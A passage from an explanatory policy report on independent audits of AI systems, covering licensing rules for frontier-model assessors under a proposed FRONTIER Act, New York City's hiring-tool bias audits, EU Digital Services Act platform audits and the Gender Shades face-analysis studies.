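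The bill also provides no money for overseeing IVOs. It charges developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of handling their disclosure statements.

### Losing a licence when a model proves unsafe

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence. Most concern the IVO's own conduct, such as a misleading plan, a loss of independence or a failure to follow its own methods. Another is that new technology has made those methods obsolete. The most unusual is that models the IVO verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

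There is one exception. The IVO keeps its licence if it can show that it identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to apply the remedy was to blame, not any weakness in the IVO's own work. Here is how the rule would seem to apply if Alder's model had a weak filter against biological misuse:

| What happened | Would the IVO keep its licence? |
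|---|---|
| The IVO reported the weak filter and recommended a good repair, which Alder ignored | Yes |
| The IVO missed the weak filter | No |
| Alder made the repair that the IVO recommended, but the repair was inadequate | No |
| The IVO approved the filter in January and reported its mistake in March, and Alder repaired the filter at once | Apparently not |
| Attackers defeated the filter by a method that nobody could have foreseen | Probably, because the bill counts only foreseeable risks |

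The rule would discourage an IVO from approving weak safeguards to please a client, because doing so would risk its whole business. The IVO couldn't defend itself by showing that it had completed every step in its manual. The government also wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. If university researchers showed that Alder's filter was easy to defeat, the Under Secretary could conclude that the risk had been too high all along.

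The fourth case exposes a serious flaw in the bill, which requires an IVO to report when an earlier approval is no longer valid. By filing that report, the IVO would admit that a model it verified had "failed", and it couldn't blame Alder for ignoring a recommendation it hadn't yet made. The report would therefore give the government grounds to revoke the IVO's licence, while an IVO that kept quiet might never be caught. The bill should protect an IVO that promptly reports its own mistake, unless the mistake was reckless or part of a pattern.

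The rule could also encourage IVOs to report everything. An IVO that listed 300 possible weaknesses in each report would be more likely to have "identified" whichever one later caused trouble. Alder would have 14 days to respond to all 300 and could easily miss the important ones. The Under Secretary could prevent this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings, and by refusing the exception where an IVO had put the relevant fault near the bottom of the list.

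#### What does a disaster prove about the IVO?

The IVO wouldn't automatically lose its licence after a disaster. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its risks, and a model with a small, acceptable risk could still cause a disaster. But officials would have to apply this test afterwards, under public pressure, when almost any risk would seem to have been too high.

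Imagine that four out of five IVOs are careful and the fifth is careless. The clients of a careful IVO have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those of a careless one have a 1% chance. If a disaster occurs, the probability that the IVO was careless rises from 20% to about 71%. That is strong evidence, but a government that revoked the licence after every disaster would punish a careful IVO about 29% of the time.

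The absence of disasters is much less informative. After five years without one, the probability that an IVO is careless has only fallen from 20% to about 19%. The government can't wait for results to show which assessors are good, so it would have to inspect their work.

Food safety law handles this better. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certified a supplier later linked to a disease outbreak. The agency can make an exception if an investigation shows that the auditor had good grounds for the certification. A similar exception in the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary punish careless assessors without removing careful ones that were unlucky.

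### Could private regulators compete?

The federal licence resembles the licences in regulatory markets, an idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of injuries from self-driving cars, and license several private regulators. Every company in the field would have to hire one of them and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

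Hadfield and Clark argue that governments write rules too slowly for AI and lack the specialists to write them well. Private regulators competing for clients have a reason to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety, whereas a single official test gives people little reason to look for a better one. If one regulator required 500 hours of manual tests and another found an automated method that caught the same faults for a tenth of the price, companies would switch to the second.

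Two of the 2026 texts borrow parts of this theory. IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would propose their own methods and compete for very large developers as clients, but they could only recommend changes. Under an early version of SB 813, private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would have issued the certificates that carried legal immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

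#### Will developers choose the most lenient?

A lenient regulator saves its clients money and time, which gives them a reason to choose it. Competition between regulators may therefore lower standards, as it seems to have done among credit rating agencies. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less useful for predicting defaults.

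Hadfield and Clark propose that the government measure results and remove lenient regulators. This could work for self-driving cars. If the target is one injury per million miles and a regulator's clients drive 100 million miles a year, the government should expect about 100 injuries. A total of 130 would be very unlikely by chance alone, so the government could confront the regulator within a year.

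The government can't do the same for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because the target would be close to zero and nearly every regulator, even a lenient one, would meet it nearly every year. It would need substitutes, such as repeat assessments by a second IVO, trials with planted faults, and counts of near misses. These all measure the quality of the regulator's work instead of the safety of its clients, so the government would be back to judging methods, which the theory was meant to avoid.

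Competition also requires enough IVOs. If only two or three were licensed, developers would have little choice, and the government would find it hard to remove one. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for products such as customer-service agents or medical chatbots, which have many users and frequent, measurable failures, than for the largest developers.

#### Can the government judge the experts?

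Overseeing five assessors takes fewer specialists than assessing every developer, but those specialists still have to understand the work. When the Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it let Boeing employees do much of the work. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international review found that the agency's own staff had not known enough about the flight-control software involved to assess it independently.

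The FRONTIER Act would let expert panels advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. Their advice would help with specialised questions, such as whether a test for biological weapons is sound. But many of the best-qualified people work for developers or IVOs, or hope to, so the panels would need conflict-of-interest rules as strict as those for the assessors.

The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, so it doesn't have to follow government pay scales, and its chair earned more than $600,000 in 2024. Critics called such salaries excessive, but a body overseeing AI auditors would struggle to hire on ordinary government pay, because candidates could earn far more at an AI developer.

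An overseer would have few frontier audits to inspect. If each inspection took five specialists two months, and each specialist cost $400,000 a year, one inspection would cost about $333,000 and ten would cost $3.3 million. A levy on developers that spend billions on AI could easily cover that. For hiring tools and other everyday systems, the overseer would have to inspect a small random sample of audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

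## What have legally required audits achieved so far?

Two laws have required independent audits of algorithms for long enough to show results. New York City's rule on hiring tools took effect in July 2023, and the EU's rule on very large online platforms produced its first reports in late 2024. Both have led to audits, but there is much less evidence that either has improved a system. The Illinois audits have not begun yet.

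### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. The tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

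The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the city replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
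| White men | 300 | 162 | 54% | 0.98 |
| White women | 300 | 159 | 53% | 0.96 |
| Black women | 200 | 69 | 34.5% | 0.63 |

The ratio is 0.84 both for all women compared with all men and for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants, which is above the common 0.80 threshold. The extent of the tool's bias against Black women is visible only in the categories that combine race and sex.

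Comparing scores with the median can also hide a disparity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

The audit has no minimum passing ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.63 ratio and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

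An auditor counts as independent if it can exercise objective and impartial judgment. It can't have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor during the audit, or hold a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

The law also gives auditors a lot of freedom over method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they may exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the summary discloses it. The law doesn't specify how auditors get access to the tool or what evidence they collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) listed data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems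 they met. They had collected and analysed audits done under the law, and they work for Eticas, which built a tool to automate these audits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13.

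The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions from other factors. A company whose recruiters see a score but treat it as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish would be 100% if only the 18 employers that published audits used covered tools, but 10% if 180 employers did. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a condition the researchers called "null compliance".

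Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but the researchers suggest that employers' discretion could also explain the results. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and ten get a ratio below 0.8. If eight of those ten decide that the law doesn't cover their tool and publish nothing, the public sees 32 audits, of which only two (6%) have a ratio below 0.8, although the true share is 25%.

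### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same number and found 17 potential breaches, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be breaches, since the Comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

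The agency relied mostly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in the whole period. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about the tools to the city's helpline never reached the agency. But even a perfect helpline would not have helped much, because people can't complain about a missing audit if they don't know the tool exists. According to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which often left applicants unaware that a tool was screening them.

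According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement of the city's law "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations. The agency promised to adopt most of them, and DLA Piper told employers they might face stricter enforcement. In August, a legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's report as the main development under the law. There seems to be no published evidence yet that more employers are posting audits.

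### How the EU audits large platforms

Companies cannot decide for themselves whether Article 37 of the Digital Services Act covers them. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population uses each month, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties, from having a contact point for users to assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children.

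The independence rules are stricter than New York's. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell them for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology.

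For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't change the conclusion, according to the delegated regulation reproduced by Eurlexa. A negative opinion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 74 of 75 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that met none.

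Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor whose opinion is not positive must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The platform then has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation but must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. The platform must publish this report and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit, but can redact confidential information as long as regulators get the full text.

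ChatGPT will soon be subject to these audits. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. The first group of platforms published their audits about 19 months after designation, so on the same timetable ChatGPT's would appear around March 2028.

### What the platform auditors concluded

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG does some of these audits, so it has an interest in their reputation.

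| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

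Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, probably because it includes the two reports without an overall opinion. The marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have published their first reports in 2025 but had not done so by December.

KPMG describes the fall in negative opinions as a steady improvement. Some of the improvement may be real, but the percentages for individual duties exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives a platform negative opinions on six of 60 duties, the rate is 10%. If nothing changes the next year except that the auditor declines to judge four of those six, the rate falls to two of 56, or under 4%.

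The figures for a single platform can also change sharply for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so one negative opinion could count several times.

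The third round of reports under the Digital Services Act is coming out now. Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December that some were still missing (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, which gives auditors a firmer standard than they had in the first round.

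### What critics say, and how the auditors answer

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the lawyer Daniel Holznagel (2025) reviews most of the first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and finds them long, repetitive and unambitious. His main criticism is that the auditors reached no conclusion on some duties. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's, because the European Commission was already investigating the companies over those duties.

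The auditors reply that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The concern about evidence is reasonable, but every auditor works without some evidence, and readers most need an independent opinion on the duties a regulator has doubts about. FTI found a simple solution, which was to judge X's duties despite the investigation and state in its report, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), that it did not mean to prejudge any official proceedings.

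A related complaint is that auditors let platforms interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. EY used the Act's wording as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook applied this rule without judging whether seven was too many.

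Accountants can fairly answer that vague duties had no settled meaning in the first year, and that each auditor might have invented a different standard. Holznagel thinks such disagreement would be useful because it would help regulators and courts work out what the law requires. An auditor could also report the platform's definition and say that it seems generous, without claiming to settle the legal question.

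Because of this caution, EY's first audits of Facebook and Instagram did not flag a problem that a court later ordered Meta to fix. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but campaigners complained that it did not stay on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent for Dutch users.

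Holznagel also criticises how little the auditors tested. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and saw that the confirmation arrived. A platform that failed to confirm one report in ten would pass a single test 90% of the time. For recommender systems, the algorithms that decide which posts or videos people see, EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no assurance on design, operation or monitoring. EY explained that algorithms may contain biases and may not always work as intended, which Holznagel argues, with some justification, is a reason to examine them.

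When checking the duty to assess systemic risks, the auditors mostly looked at whether the platform had a documented process and seldom asked whether it had found the right risks. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) reports that a review of the platforms' risk assessments from 2023 to 2025 concluded that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

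The reports do contain some useful facts that outsiders had not known, such as how Facebook defines "frequently" and that it considers 72 hours a prompt response time for a user's complaint.

### X changes its auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on managing systemic risk. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not provide it. FTI also found signs that X enforced its rules differently for accounts that were verified or had many followers.

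X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no opinion on ten duties under investigation, including those on which FTI had given a negative opinion. BDO did not give a negative opinion on any single duty, but its overall opinion was negative because of the ten missing opinions. It wrote that the overall opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". EY faced the same problem at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion.

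X may have had other reasons for the change, and some audit systems require companies to rotate auditors. But only two of the 19 services changed auditors between the rounds, and one of them had received the most critical report. The independence rules did not prevent this because they restrict the auditor's other business with the platform, not the platform's freedom to change auditors.

### How the findings compare with the Commission's

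The Commission has fined three platforms under the Act, and in each case at least one audit that could have alerted readers to the breach either did not mention it or was missing.

| Platform | Commission's decision | What the auditors had concluded |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million in December 2025, over its paid "verified" badge, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data | BDO gave no opinion on any of these duties in 2025 |
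| Temu | €200 million in May 2026, over its 2024 risk assessment | No audit report published by December 2025 |
| AliExpress | €550 million in July 2026, for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products | The first auditor gave no opinion on assessing or reducing risks |

*EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes X's breaches, and PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* lists the DSA articles involved. In July 2026 the Commission also accused TikTok of failing to protect minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Protecting minors was one of the duties KPMG had skipped in TikTok's first audit.

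In these cases, the audits gave the public little warning of the failures that led to the largest penalties. The auditors had a policy of not answering, so nobody can tell whether they would have missed the breaches.

The Commission also judged the substance of platforms' compliance, whereas most auditors had judged procedure. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticizes Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An auditor who checked only that Temu had a scoring method and a signed document might have passed the same risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults both AliExpress's risk assessment and its measures against those risks.

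### An audit that no law required

The best-known evidence that an audit can change an AI system comes from two face-analysis studies in 2018 that no one commissioned. In the first, *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ guessed a person's gender, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies these results before publishing them.

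Raji and Buolamwini reported the figures from their retest in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error on darker-skinned women, first test | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

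The three named companies had all released new versions within months of learning their results. This is much better evidence than either law has produced, because the researchers ran the same test before and after, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they might also have improved, from even higher error rates, and all five companies had commercial reasons to make fewer errors.

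*Saving Face* (2020) tested several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task on which researchers had already tested both publicly. Both companies had updated their products after those earlier results came out. The larger gaps on other tasks fit the worry that companies fix only the problems a study publishes.

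A company can also respond by withdrawing a system. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped using its photo-cropping software for most image previews after users complained that it favoured white faces, and outside researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed the bias.

### Which audits lead to accountability?

Birhane and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies in *AI auditing* (2024), and found that only some of them led to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises their argument as a warning against treating an audit as only a measurement. The auditor also needs to know why the audit is taking place and what it should change. Birhane and colleagues also warn of "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to look accountable without being so.

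Many of the audits outside academia led to penalties or changes. In 2023, for example, the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The regulator could both investigate and impose the fine, whereas auditors under the New York and EU rules cannot fine anyone. Audits that led to a fine or a scandal are easier to find than audits that everyone ignored, which weakens the comparison.

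The three systems described here differ on the points that Birhane and colleagues think important.

| | New York City | EU platforms | Face analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided what the audit covered? | The employer decides whether its tool is covered | The Commission designates the service, but the platform defines many of the standards | The researchers |
| Who chose the auditor? | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform | Nobody; the researchers chose the companies |
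| Who read the results? | Anyone who finds the summary | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | The companies first, then everyone |
| Who enforced? | A city agency that relied mostly on complaints | The Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Nobody, though customers and journalists applied pressure |

Legal force alone evidently doesn't explain the results. The face-analysis researchers had no legal powers, but they chose a clear measure, named the companies, and later retested their products. None of the companies could declare itself exempt or replace the auditors. The researchers' method suited a product that anyone could buy and test, but it would not have worked on a hiring tool that only the employer can see. The EU can impose heavy penalties, but so far the Commission has done so mainly through its own investigations.

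### Did the audited systems improve?

Plenty of evidence shows that the EU's audits take place, but only a little shows that they lead companies to fix problems. Google (2025) published an audit of its app store with a separate category for failures that the company had since corrected. In KPMG's comparison, the share of negative audit opinions on the rules for advertising archives fell from about 63% to 19% in a year, and negative opinions on the rules for recommender systems disappeared. But the share of negative opinions on whether platforms promptly tell people what they decided about a report of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. Most of these duties concern notices, records and explanations, and a platform can explain its recommender system more clearly without changing what the system recommends.

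There is less sign of progress on harder questions. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change between two rounds of reports in how platforms address risks to elections and public debate. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

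There is no good evidence on whether New York's audits have made tools fairer. Yearly audits of the same tool could show a trend in its impact ratio, but that ratio can change even when the tool does not. Suppose a tool selects everyone with a particular certificate. In the first year, 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have one, a ratio of 0.75. The next year a local college trains more women, the figure for women rises to 36%, and the ratio becomes 0.90. To find out whether the tool itself had become fairer, an auditor would have to run the old and new versions on the same applications, which the law doesn't require.
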